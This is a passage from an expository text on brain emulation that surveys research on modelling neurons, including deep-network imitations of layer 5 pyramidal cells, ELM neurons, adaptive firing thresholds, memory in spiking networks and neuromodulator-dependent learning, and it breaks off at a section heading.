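They measured how accurately the network predicted spikes using the area under the curve (AUC). The network scores each millisecond by how likely a spike is, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They made the network larger until it fitted well, then repeated this with simpler cells.

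| Cell imitated | Network that fitted well | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIF neuron with 100 synapses | 1 hidden unit | AUC 0.997 |
| One branch with nine NMDA synapses | 1 layer of 4 units | Correlation of 0.99 with the peak voltage |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | AUC 0.9913 |
| Full layer 5 neuron | 7 layers of 128 units | AUC 0.9911 |

These figures come from the preprint. In the published version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the network needed five to eight layers to model the full cell, and one hidden layer was still enough for the cell without NMDA receptors. The network also predicted the cell's responses well for inputs very different from those used in training.

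NMDA receptors therefore account for most, but not all, of the difficulty. Even with the receptors removed, the single unit that could imitate an LIF neuron could not imitate the layer 5 cell. Removing them also left the cell's outermost dendrites with almost no influence on when it fired, so the trained network gave inputs there a weight of almost zero.

An AUC of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because a cell that fires once a second has 999 milliseconds without a spike for every one with a spike. If the network wrongly predicted a spike in only 0.2 per cent of those empty milliseconds, it would produce about two false spikes for each real one, though some of these would be real spikes predicted a millisecond or two early or late. In a brain model, such errors would feed into other neurons, and the experiment did not test their effect there.

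Beniaguev and colleagues called the number of layers an upper bound on the cell's complexity, since a much smaller network might exist that their training had failed to find. They released their data so that others could look for one.

### The same cell with far fewer parameters

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) built a much smaller model by including some of what biologists know about neurons. The networks in the earlier study had no memory, so they had to recalculate the cell's state from a long stretch of past input. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron carries its state forward in memory units that decay like the voltage of an LIF neuron, each at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses the new inputs and the current memory to calculate how to update each unit. The output is a weighted sum of the units.

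The deep network needed about 10 million parameters to reach an AUC of 0.991, while the ELM neuron needed about 53,000. A second version, which first added up the inputs from neighbouring synapses in groups to imitate stretches of dendrite, reached that AUC with about 8,000. One variant with 15 memory units needed 5,329.

Spieler and colleagues then removed or restricted parts of the model to see which mattered. The model needed 10 to 20 memory units, whereas an LIF neuron has one state variable. The units did not need to be especially slow, since a time constant of around 25 milliseconds, typical of a neuron's membrane, was good enough even when every unit shared it. Taking out the hidden layer made the predictions much worse. So a point neuron seems to lack several quantities that change separately and affect one another, roughly as one would expect in a dendritic tree whose branches can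 be in different states.

The smallest versions could be that small because they used information about which synapses were neighbours, and their predictions got worse when Spieler and colleagues scrambled it. A connectome that lists only how many synapses join each pair of neurons lacks this information, because it leaves out where the synapses sit on the dendrites. Electron microscope images do show these positions, so someone making a connectome for an emulation would do well to keep them.

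The amount of computation an emulation needs also changes a good deal. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If simulating each one took one multiplication per parameter every millisecond, the whole cortex would need about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> multiplications a second with the deep network and about 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> with the 8,000-parameter ELM neuron. The second figure is close to the top of Carlsmith's main range for the whole brain, which did not assume complicated dendrites. These estimates are rough because cortical neurons vary and nobody has fitted an ELM neuron to each type.

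### Whether human neurons are harder to copy

Rat neurons may be a poor guide to human ones. Shapira and colleagues report that a model of a human pyramidal neuron from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. Networks of a given depth also imitated the human models less accurately than they did the rat models.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *FCI neuron TCNs*, turned this into an index and applied it to 24 model neurons. They trained the same kind of three-layer network on each and calculated

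FCI = log<sub>10</sub>(1000(1 − AUC)) / log<sub>10</sub>(1000(1 − 0.9))

The denominator is always 2. A higher score means the cell is harder to imitate. A cell that the network imitates with an AUC of 0.9 scores 1, an AUC of 0.99 gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0.999 gives 0. They calculated the AUC only on simulations in which the cell fired once a second on average, because differences in firing rate could distort the comparison.

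According to PsyPost's article on this study, *The secret to human cognition*, the scores rose significantly when the models had human-like synapses, with more NMDA receptors that react more sharply to voltage. The result therefore depends partly on how well researchers have measured those synapses. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human neurons produce NMDA spikes less readily than rodent neurons, apparently because human dendrites are wider. Both findings could be right, since a larger dendritic tree may have room for more NMDA spikes even if each is harder to trigger. But together they make it hard to say how much more complicated human neurons are in a living brain.

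Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), the press release for the index study, links the result to human thought and learning. This link goes well beyond what the index measures, because a cell could be very hard to imitate under random input due to quirks that contribute nothing to thinking.

### Imitating a cell and supporting a network

Spieler and colleagues similarly note of their own work that a neuron in a brain does not have to imitate another neuron. A model that predicts every response of a cell is good enough for any network the cell might belong to, but a cruder model may be good enough for the cell's actual network if the other cells never use the responses the model gets wrong. The missing dendritic detail may then be decoupled, in the sense used earlier, from the signals that matter.

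There is some evidence that dendrites could help a neuron compute. In *What can a neuron compute* (2026), researchers trained the synapses of a detailed model of a single neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The model learned to classify images and sounds much more accurately than a leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It could also tell whether an odd or even number of ten inputs were active, a task that usually takes a network with several layers. Its performance dropped markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors or collapsed the dendrites. But the training algorithm adjusted both the strengths and the positions of synapses, and brains may have no comparable way of finding such good arrangements.

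It is less clear whether this helps a whole network. *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by error-backpropagating mirror neuron* describes networks of detailed neurons that did about as well on standard image tests as ordinary artificial networks with the same layout.

In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) asked how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between more neurons and more complicated ones. They trained networks of ELM neurons on two tasks, adding spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. Networks with very few neurons or very simple ones did badly, and the best results lay in between. With four times as many parameters, the best network tested on text had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each, up from 512 neurons with 15 each. All the results are for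 ELM neurons, and the number of parameters is a poor stand-in for the energy and space that limit a real brain.

Adding neurons also improved performance when their complexity stayed the same, so a large network of simple units can make up for some of what each unit lacks. An AI designer can take advantage of this, but someone emulating a brain has less freedom because the brain fixes the number of neurons and how they connect. Replacing each pyramidal neuron with one point neuron removes whatever its dendrites were doing, without adding neurons to compensate. A modeller could instead replace each pyramidal neuron with a small group of point neurons, much as three of them solved the problem of the two branches, but an ELM neuron might then be simpler.

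Machine Learning for Science (2025) describes Jaxley, software that can train networks of detailed neurons on cognitive tasks, which should make comparisons like these easier. These comparisons still use networks that researchers trained from scratch. Building the same brain circuit with and without the detail is a more direct test.

### One visual cortex built twice

In *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2020), Yazan Billeh and colleagues built two versions of a model of the part of a mouse's cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. Both had about 230,000 neurons in 17 classes, with the same connections and the same visual input. In one version, the roughly 52,000 neurons at the centre had realistic dendrites and several kinds of ion channel, and simple LIF neurons surrounded them. In the other, every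 cell was a point neuron somewhat richer than a basic LIF neuron.

Billeh and colleagues compared the two models with each other and with recordings from awake mice. After tuning, the models had similar distributions of firing rates, even though they represented each cell very differently. This is probably the best evidence that point neurons can be good enough for a cortical circuit. But Billeh and colleagues limited their conclusion to firing rates and the questions they had investigated, and two models with similar firing rates can still differ in when each cell fires.

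They also adjusted the synaptic strengths separately in each version, so the point neurons could partly make up for their missing dendrites. Someone emulating a particular person would instead want to take the strengths from that person's brain. If those strengths only produce the right activity in a cell with the right dendrites, copying them into point neurons would introduce errors. A standard correction for each type of cell might fix this if the dendrites only weaken and delay their inputs, but it would not be enough if the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses.

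The detailed version could not settle that question, because its passive dendrites conducted signals to the cell body but could not produce NMDA spikes. The comparison therefore tested whether a model can leave out the cable properties of dendrites, but provided little evidence about the feature that had made the layer 5 neuron so hard to imitate. The two results fit together fairly well. Without NMDA receptors, one layer of artificial units was enough to copy the cell, so a circuit of cells with passive dendrites should be fairly easy to simplify.

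A point neuron can't by itself produce the voltages that electrodes pick up outside cells, because these arise as current enters a neuron in one place and leaves in another. In *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations of primary visual cortex* (2023), Atle Rimehaug and colleagues used a detailed model with dendrites to reproduce both these currents and the firing of the cells. Moving synapses to different places on the dendrites changed the pattern of currents but had little effect on firing rates. Changing the strengths of synapses could alter firing rates with little effect on the currents. Checking a model against recordings of these voltages may therefore require dendrites, even if the circuit's firing rates hardly depend on them.

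### Detailed neurons in a behaving model

The visual cortex models produced neural activity but no behaviour. Spaun, a large brain model made of LIF neurons, performs tasks. In *BioSpaun* (2016), Chris Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Xuan Choo replaced some of its neurons with ones that had several compartments and realistic ion channels. The new model did about as well as the original at recognising digits, remembering lists and counting.

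This shows that the functions built into Spaun don't depend on the exact type of neuron. It is weaker evidence that a real brain would work as well with point neurons. Eliasmith's method specifies what each group of neurons should represent, then calculates connection strengths that achieve it. The designers had already chosen functions that LIF neurons could carry out, so the tasks didn't require any extra computation in the dendrites. The comparison also measured how well the model performed, not whether its individual cells fired like those of a person doing the same tasks.

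The ion channels also let Eliasmith and colleagues simulate the effect of tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to produce spikes. They reduced the sodium current in the detailed neurons and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. An LIF neuron has no sodium channels. A modeller could raise its threshold or weaken its output instead, but would first have to know how the drug changes the neuron as a whole, which is part of what the detailed model is meant to predict.

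Modelling such a drug requires ion channels, but not necessarily dendrites, because a point neuron with Hodgkin-Huxley currents also has a sodium current that the modeller can reduce. Other drugs can be modelled with even less detail. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews models that replace whole populations of neurons with a few average quantities but keep the speed at which different receptors act. By altering these speeds, researchers have modelled the shift from waking activity to slow waves like those seen under anaesthesia. Bossard and colleagues warn that reproducing brain activity in this way does not identify a unique molecular cause, because different molecular changes can produce the same activity across the brain.

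They think questions about dendrites or the exact timing of spikes require detailed neuron models, but these models still take a lot of computing power to run. Simulating ten minutes of activity in one detailed model of a rat's somatosensory cortex takes about six days on clusters with 120 processors, more than 800 times slower than real time.

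## Slow changes in a neuron's firing threshold

An LIF neuron has neither dendrites nor an adaptive threshold. Many real neurons become harder to excite as they fire, so under a steady input they fire quickly at first and then slow down. Neuroscientists call this spike-frequency adaptation. A modeller can include it with one extra state variable per neuron, far fewer than dendrites require.

### Why a neuron becomes harder to excite

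A spike begins when sodium channels open and let positive charge into the cell. Within about a millisecond, most of these channels inactivate, meaning that they close and cannot reopen until the voltage has been low for a while. Most recover within milliseconds, but repeated firing pushes some into a slower kind of inactivation that can last for seconds. This raises the firing threshold, because with fewer channels available, it takes a higher voltage to open enough of them to start a spike.

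Slow potassium currents have a similar effect. Some potassium channels open gradually during firing, or in response to the calcium that enters with each spike, and then stay open for a while. Positive charge leaves through them, which lowers the neuron's voltage. The threshold itself doesn't change, but a neuron whose voltage is 3 millivolts lower needs the same extra input as one whose threshold is 3 millivolts higher, which is why *Impact of slow K+ currents on spike generation can be described by an adaptive threshold model* can treat the two alike. Some neuromodulators strengthen or weaken these currents, so how much a neuron adapts can vary over time.

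Salaj, Subramoney and colleagues (2021) report in *Spike frequency adaptation supports network computations on temporally dispersed information* that about 20 per cent of excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex adapt, and about 40 per cent in the human frontal lobe. They add that nobody has rigorously surveyed how long the adaptation lasts, although some experiments found that a neuron's past firing still affected it 20 seconds later.

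Neurons also adjust their excitability over hours and days. In 1999 Niraj Desai, Lana Rutherford and Gina Turrigiano silenced cultured cortical neurons for two days and found that the cells then responded more strongly to the same current, because their ion channels had changed. This is homeostasis, a process that pushes a quantity back towards its normal range. *Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing* (Fitz, Hagoort and Petersson, 2024) explains why a model that learns needs something similar. If synapses strengthen whenever the neurons they connect are active together, activity can grow uncontrollably unless the synapses weaken again or the neurons become less excitable. A fixed baseline threshold for each neuron would probably be enough for a one-minute run, but not for weeks of learning.

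### The adaptive threshold model

The simplest model keeps the LIF equation and replaces the constant threshold with

θ(t) = θ<sub>0</sub> + a(t)

Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the baseline threshold. Each spike raises *a* by a fixed step, and between spikes *a* decays towards zero with time constant τ<sub>a</sub>, which is usually much longer than the membrane's.

The neuron in the earlier example had a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds, RI of 20 millivolts and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest. It fired every 27.7 milliseconds, or 36 times a second. If each spike adds 0.2 millivolts to the threshold and τ<sub>a</sub> is 700 milliseconds, the second interval is about 28.5 milliseconds, barely longer than the first. But only about 4 per cent of the increase decays before the next spike, so the increases add up.

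If the neuron settles at r spikes a second, the threshold is higher on average by 0.2 × 0.7 × r, or 0.14r millivolts. Putting this into the formula for the interval gives

1/r = −0.02 ln(1 − (15 + 0.14r)/20)

At 36 spikes a second, the threshold would rise by 5 millivolts, the voltage could no longer reach it, and the neuron would stop firing. At 10 spikes a second, the threshold would rise by only 1.4 millivolts, and the neuron would fire faster than 10 times a second. The firing rate therefore settles near 22 spikes a second, with the threshold about 3 millivolts above its baseline.

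If the input stops, less than 1 per cent of the voltage remains after 100 milliseconds. The threshold recovers much more slowly and is still about 1.1 millivolts too high after 700 milliseconds. If the same current returns at that moment, the neuron takes about 32.5 milliseconds to fire its first spike, 5 milliseconds longer than a rested neuron. The delay depends on the neuron's activity most of a second earlier, information that an ordinary LIF neuron would have lost.

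### Predicting the spikes of real neurons

To test such a model, researchers inject a fluctuating current into a real neuron and check whether the model fires at the same times when it receives the same current. Ryota Kobayashi, Yasuhiro Tsubo and Shigeru Shinomoto (2009) designed a model to predict these spike times. Its threshold jumps after each spike and then decays on two timescales. The model doesn't reset the voltage after a spike, so only the raised threshold stops it from firing again immediately. *Induction and Consolidation of Calcium-Based Homo- and Heterosynaptic Potentiation and Depression* (2016), which uses the model to study synapses, sets the time constants at 10 and 200 milliseconds. The shorter one represents the fast sodium and potassium currents of the spike, and the longer one represents slower currents. Kobayashi and colleagues could imitate cells that fire regularly,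 in bursts or very fast by changing only three numbers in the threshold rule. Their model won one of the challenges in a 2009 international spike-prediction competition.

Two timescales may still be too few. Christian Pozzorini and colleagues (2013) found that adaptation in mouse pyramidal neurons lasted more than 20 seconds and roughly followed a power law. An effect that decays exponentially always takes the same time to halve, whereas one that decays in proportion to 1/t takes longer each time, halving between one second and two and again between two and four. A modeller can approximate a power law by adding several exponentials, but each one adds a state variable to the model.

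*Temporal decorrelation by SK channels enables efficient neural coding and perception of natural stimuli* (2016) found a use for such a long tail in the pyramidal neurons of electric fish. An LIF neuron with a power-law adaptation current reproduced the recordings well. Like the real cells, it responded more strongly to fast changes in the stimulus than to slow ones. Without the adaptation, it responded equally to both. Natural signals change slowly much of the time, so a neuron that responds less to slow changes fires fewer spikes that repeat what it has already signalled.

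The largest comparison is *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* (2018), in which Teeter, Iyer and colleagues fitted up to five models to each of 645 neurons from the mouse visual cortex. They tested each model on a noisy current not used for fitting, and calculated how much of the variation in spike timing the model explained at a resolution of 10 milliseconds. A neuron doesn't repeat its spikes exactly when it receives the same current twice, so they divided this figure by how well the neuron's responses to the same current predicted each other. The table gives the median scores in per cent.

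| Model | All neurons | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain LIF neuron | 70.2 | 74.7 | 68.0 |
| 2. Model 1 with realistic resets and a threshold that rises after each spike | 67.7 | 73.6 | 65.2 |
| 3. Model 1 with two slow currents after each spike | 72.4 | 80.7 | 67.5 |
| 4. Models 2 and 3 combined | 75.9 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| 5. Model 4 with a threshold that also depends on recent voltage | 77.6 | 84.1 | 74.8 |

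The plain LIF neuron did rather well, and all the additions together gained about seven points. Adding a rising threshold made the second model worse than the first, but Teeter and colleagues measured that rise from sets of three brief pulses, so it mainly describes the recovery from a single spike. The slow adaptation in their models comes from the currents added at the third level, which build up over many spikes. A modeller could have written those currents as an adaptive threshold instead, so the table is not evidence against adaptive thresholds.

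The gains also varied between cell types. The median score for one group of neurons in layer 6 of the cortex rose from 70.2 to 83.2 per cent between the first model and the last, while for another excitatory group it fell from 66.6 to 63.4. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because only about 250 of the 645 neurons had the recordings needed for the second, fourth and fifth models. The test also favoured point neurons, because the current went straight into the cell body and the dendrites had little effect.

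### Networks that have to remember for seconds

A few points of accuracy in a single cell can make a much larger difference in a network, because an input's effect on an LIF neuron's voltage fades within a tenth of a second and many tasks take longer than that.

Bellec, Salaj and colleagues (2018), in *Long short-term memory and learning-to-learn in networks of spiking neurons*, trained networks of 220 spiking neurons to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network received an image's 784 pixels one at a time, a millisecond apart, and then had to name the digit. Networks in which 100 of the neurons had adaptive thresholds with a 700-millisecond decay averaged 92.0 per cent accuracy, while equally large networks of plain LIF neurons averaged 60.9 per cent. An LSTM, an artificial network with built-in memory units, reached 98.5 per cent in its best run.

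Salaj and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, explain how the thresholds store a memory. Suppose a network has to remember whether a light appeared on the left or the right. One neuron fires for left and another for right, and firing raises a neuron's threshold. When a recall signal later excites both neurons equally, the one that fired before responds more weakly. If the neuron for right fires more, the light was on the left.

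With 500 adaptive neurons, this method could store a 20-bit pattern for up to 1.6 seconds, with over 99 per cent accuracy, while other patterns kept arriving. A network without adaptation did no better than chance. Salaj and colleagues couldn't work out the stored pattern from the network's firing during the delay, because the thresholds stored it. An emulation started from a recording of a living brain would therefore miss such a memory if the recording captured only the firing at a single instant. A recording of the last 20 seconds or so would be enough to calculate the thresholds.

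The table lists the percentage of correct answers in the two studies.

| Task | With adaptation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Digits shown pixel by pixel (Bellec and colleagues) | 92.0 | 60.9 |
| Speech sounds, classified every 10 milliseconds (Bellec and colleagues) | 66.8 | 63 |
| Spoken keywords (Salaj and colleagues) | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| One bit held for about 2 seconds (Salaj and colleagues) | 99.6 | 51 |
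| Exclusive-or of two pulses, answered after a delay (Salaj and colleagues) | 95.2 | 61.3 |
| Letters judged by a changing rule (Salaj and colleagues) | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| Copying or reversing five symbols (Salaj and colleagues) | 95.9 | 0 |

The gain was small for speech and very large when the network had to remember something over a delay. In the task with the changing rule, the network reads a stream of digits and letters. After a 1, it has to respond to an X that follows an A, and after a 2, it has to respond to a Y that follows a B, so it has to remember both the current rule and the relevant letter.

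The plain network's score of 0.4 per cent may understate its accuracy, because a trial counted as correct only if all 90 outputs were right. A network that got 94 per cent of its individual outputs right, with errors scattered at random, would also pass only about 0.4 per cent of trials.

In the same task, the network scored 95.4 per cent when a tenth of its neurons adapted, 97.8 per cent when half did, and 72.0 per cent when all of them did. Someone emulating a brain would therefore benefit from finding out which cells adapt, rather than giving every cell the same rule.

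The settings in Bellec and colleagues' study also imply that each spike raised a neuron's threshold by about a quarter of its baseline, compared with just over 1 per cent in the worked example. Such strong adaptation may have made memory easier to learn than more realistic thresholds would have.

### Other ways to provide the same memory

Language depends on a similar kind of memory, since the listener has to remember the early words of a sentence until the later ones arrive. Fitz, Uhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Neuronal spike-rate adaptation supports working memory in language processing*, simulated circuits that received sentences word by word and had to work out who did what to whom. As the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Adaptation in single neurons provides memory for language processing* (2020) explains, "the cat chases a dog" and "the cat is chased by a dog" contain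 similar words but mean different things. The researchers varied the biological features of the circuits and found that adaptation in single neurons could supply the memory for this task without continuous firing or any change in the synapses. Slower adaptation made the memory last longer, but if the memory lasted too long, traces of earlier words interfered with later ones.

However, other slow processes can perform some of the same functions. *Silent memory for language processing*, a 2016 poster, reports that slowly decaying synaptic currents, like those through NMDA receptors, gave a circuit memory comparable to that from adaptation. Salaj and colleagues found that synapses that weaken with repeated use did about as well as adaptation on the digit task, but much worse at holding a single bit. *Power-law adaptation in the presynaptic vesicle cycle* (2025) models how synapses use up and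 replace their stores of neurotransmitter, and finds adaptation that lasts from hundreds of milliseconds to minutes.

A network therefore seems to need some slow state variable for these tasks, but it doesn't have to be the threshold. An emulation still has to include the slow variables that the emulated brain uses, and a real brain probably uses several at once.

Researchers have since put adaptive neurons to practical use. *Spiking neural network decoders of finger forces from high-density intramuscular microelectrode arrays* (2026), for example, uses thresholds with a 100-millisecond decay to estimate how hard a person's fingers are pressing. Baronig, Ferrand and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) noted that adaptive neurons do better than plain LIF neurons on similar tasks, for reasons that were not well understood. They found that the usual method of dividing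 the equations into time steps can make adaptive networks unstable, and they got better results with another method. Some scores in earlier studies may therefore understate what adaptation can do.

### Taking adaptation out of a working circuit

As with the two models of the visual cortex, researchers in all these comparisons set the synapses separately for each version, which could compensate for what the simpler neurons lacked. Copying a brain's synapses into plain LIF neurons would not allow this compensation.

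*Cooperative coding of continuous variables in networks with sparsity constraint* (2025) contains equations that show how much this could matter. It describes neurons by their firing rates and finds that adaptation allows a network to have stronger connections, which help it respond faster, without raising its long-run activity. In a simplified version with one group of neurons that excite each other, the activity settles at

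x = I/(1 + A − w)

where I is the input, A the strength of adaptation and w the strength of the group's connections to itself. If A is 0.5 and w is 0.9, the activity settles at 1.7 times the input. If a modeller removes the adaptation and keeps the same connections, it settles at 10 times the input, six times as high as before.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the errors would not cancel out, because every adapting neuron would be too active. A modeller could correct the average activity by weakening the synapses or raising the thresholds, but the circuit would still lack the original's quick first response and later slowing.

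### An adaptive threshold that helps a network learn

*Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (Diehl and Cook, 2015) used an adaptive threshold mainly to spread firing more evenly across neurons. Its network learned to recognise MNIST digits from unlabelled images. It received each whole image at once, as spikes from 784 input neurons over 350 milliseconds. A synapse strengthened if its input had been active shortly before the receiving neuron fired, and weakened if it hadn't. When one neuron fired, it inhibited all the others, so different neurons came to respond to different shapes.

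In competition like this, a few neurons can win every time, so the rest never learn. In Diehl and Cook's network, each spike raised the neuron's threshold, so frequent winners became harder to excite and other neurons could win. The thresholds kept most of their increase from one image to the next, while the other variables returned to rest during the 150-millisecond gap between images.

After training, Diehl and Cook used the labels once, to match each neuron to the digit it responded to most. The network then identified 82.9 per cent of new digits with 100 excitatory neurons and 95.0 per cent with 6,400. These were good results for 2015, although a spiking network converted from an ordinary trained one had already reached 99.1 per cent. Diehl and Cook gave no score for a version without the adaptive threshold, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

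They also froze the thresholds before testing, so the threshold was a state variable while the network learned and a fixed parameter afterwards. By then each neuron had its own threshold, which depended on the images it had seen. A copy of only the trained synapses would have lost those values.

### Memory outside synaptic strengths

Bellec and colleagues went further and built a network that could learn while its synapses stayed fixed. They first trained its 300 neurons on a large family of mathematical functions, then fixed all the synapses. The network next received examples of a new function, one every 20 milliseconds, and had to predict the output for each new input. It usually predicted well after 5 to 20 examples. What it had learned about the new function had to be stored in its voltages, its ongoing spikes and the thresholds of its 120 adaptive neurons.

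That memory would fade within seconds, but a longer-lasting one seems to exist in the cerebellum, which helps to time movements. If an animal repeatedly hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye after a fixed delay, it learns to blink just before the puff is due. According to *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* (2023), animals can learn delays from 100 milliseconds to seconds. Purkinje cells, large neurons that fire steadily, hold back the cells that trigger the blink. After training, the tone makes certain Purkinje cells pause at the right moment, which releases the blink.

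On the traditional account, the timing comes from the cells that send signals to the Purkinje cell. The tone sets off a changing pattern of activity among them, so different fibres are active at different moments. Changes in synaptic strength are then enough to explain the result, because only the synapses that are active just before the puff need to weaken.

Fredrik Johansson and colleagues tested this in 2014 by stimulating the incoming fibres directly, without a tone. They replaced the puff by stimulating the climbing fibre, which normally carries that signal to the Purkinje cell. This should have left no changing pattern for the synapses to pick out. Yet, as *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* recounts, the cell learned pauses of the right length for different delays, and its firing was lowest about 75 milliseconds before the second stimulus was due. The timing persisted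 when the researchers blocked nearby inhibitory neurons. In later work, blocking a receptor called mGluR7 disrupted the timing, which suggests that a chemical process in the cell measures the delay.

This process differs from an adaptive threshold, which rises because of the neuron's own spikes, not after a learned interval. But in both cases, a cell's response depends on more than the strengths of its synapses. A plain LIF neuron with perfectly copied synapses would not reproduce the learned pause under Johansson's conditions.

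The timing memory could still be stored at the synapses. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses of Purkinje cells* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes chemistry that would let each synapse store an interval. A Purkinje cell receives input from about 200,000 fibres, so an emulation may need up to 200,000 extra numbers per cell if each synapse stores its own interval, but only one if the cell stores a single interval. A connectome doesn't include these numbers in either case.

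*The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (2016) draws a stronger conclusion from this and other experiments. It cites work on neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which a long-term memory came back after researchers eliminated the synapses that had grown during learning. It argues that the cell bodies must have kept the memory and that changes in synapses mainly express it.

That goes further than the evidence. The memory in *Aplysia* was just a stronger or weaker reflex, which a cell could store as a single value. A person's memories seem to need far more detail. Each neuron has thousands of synapses but only one adjustable threshold, so the thresholds could hold only a small fraction of what the synapses can. Most of the neuroscientists in the 2024 survey thought that long-term memories depend mainly on connections and synaptic strengths. The experiments support the idea that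 cells store something extra more strongly than the idea that synapses store little.

An emulation can start with the wrong values for the fast part of adaptation, because the errors fade within about 20 seconds. After that, only the rule for how the threshold changes matters. Errors in baseline thresholds and learned intervals last longer, so a modeller would have to measure these in the particular brain, either by recording from its cells while it was alive or by finding the molecules that set them.

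## Neuromodulators and the reconfiguring of fixed circuits

A neuron's adaptive threshold depends on how much that neuron has fired. Other cells can also change the threshold, along with many of the neuron's other properties, by releasing neuromodulators, often without a synapse between them. Neuromodulators include monoamines, which are small molecules such as dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and histamine, and neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids and are far more varied. A connectome doesn't show where these chemicals spread or which cells respond to them, so if they matter to a circuit, a modeller has to get that information some other way.

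### From release to a changed neuron

Neurons store neuropeptides, and often monoamines, in dense-core vesicles, tiny packets whose centers look dark under an electron microscope. A neuron can release their contents away from its synapses. According to *Neuroendocrine modulation sustains the C. elegans forward motor state*, the released chemicals may diffuse over long distances, and they last longer than ordinary neurotransmitters. When they reach a cell with the right receptor, the receptor usually starts a series of chemical reactions inside the cell rather than opening a channel directly. These reactions change how the cell's channels or synapses work for seconds, minutes or hours.

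Diffusion is slow over long distances because the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. A plausible diffusion rate for a small peptide in brain tissue is about 100 square micrometres a second. At that rate, it takes roughly a sixth of a second to travel 10 micrometres, 17 seconds to travel 100, and half an hour to travel a millimetre. A small number of neurons can still supply most of a human brain with dopamine or noradrenaline, because their axons branch widely and release the chemical close to its targets.

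Many modulators change a neuron's gain, which is how steeply its firing rate rises with its input. A simple formula for the rate r is

r = g(I − θ)

when the input I is above the threshold θ, and zero otherwise. Here g is the gain. With a threshold of 10 and a gain of 1, inputs of 12 and 16 produce rates of 2 and 6. Doubling the gain changes these to 4 and 12, so the neuron now distinguishes the two inputs more sharply. Lowering the threshold by 2 instead would raise both rates by the same amount, to 4 and 8.

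A small change in gain can have a large effect on neurons that excite each other. Take a group like the one in the earlier example, with outside input I and internal connections of strength w, but with a gain instead of adaptation. Ignoring the threshold, its activity x settles where x = g(I + wx), which gives

x = gI/(1 − gw)

If w is 0.8 and the gain is 1, the activity is 5 times the input. Raising the gain to 1.2 makes it 30 times the input without changing any connection. Real neurons can't fire arbitrarily fast, so the activity would level off sooner, but the example shows how a modulator could switch a circuit from one mode to another.

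*Neuromodulation—inspired gated associative memory networks* (Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues, 2025) models a different effect, in which modulators control how fast each neuron's activity can change. The network stores patterns in its connections and tries to recover one from a partial cue. The ordinary version fails once the number of patterns exceeds about 13 per cent of the number of neurons. When modulators could stop individual neurons from changing, the network stayed close to the right pattern well beyond that limit, with the same connections. How close it stayed depended on the quality of the cue, though. The modulators seem to have worked partly by freezing neurons and so preserving a good cue, which is less useful than completing a poor one.

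### Learning that depends on a modulator

Many models of learning strengthen a synapse whenever the neurons on both sides of it are active together. The three-factor rule makes this depend on a modulator as well:

Δw = η × M × x<sub>pre</sub> × x<sub>post</sub>

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, x<sub>pre</sub> and x<sub>post</sub> are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, M is the modulator's level compared with normal, and η (eta) sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.01 and the two neurons have activities of 10 and 5, the synapse strengthens by 0.5 when M is 1, weakens by 0.5 when M is −1, and doesn't change when M is 0.

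Dopamine is the usual candidate for M. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that many dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. They fire more when the reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Under the three-factor rule, the extra dopamine would strengthen the synapses that had just contributed to a successful action.

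The reward often arrives after the neurons have stopped firing, so most versions of the rule give each synapse an eligibility trace, a temporary record that its two neurons were recently active together. The trace replaces the product x<sub>pre</sub> × x<sub>post</sub> in the formula. If it decays with a time constant of one second, dopamine arriving one second later has 37 per cent of its full effect, and dopamine arriving three seconds later has 5 per cent. Experiments in mice provide good evidence for something like this. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues activated single synapses in slices of the striatum, a region that helps to select actions. Dopamine enlarged the receiving side of the synapse only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activation.

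An emulation that learns in this way needs very few numbers for dopamine but an extra state variable for every synapse with a trace. The modulator can't be left out, because the synapses never change if M is fixed at zero, and if M is fixed at 1 the network strengthens any behavior it produces, successful or not.

### One wiring diagram with several rhythms

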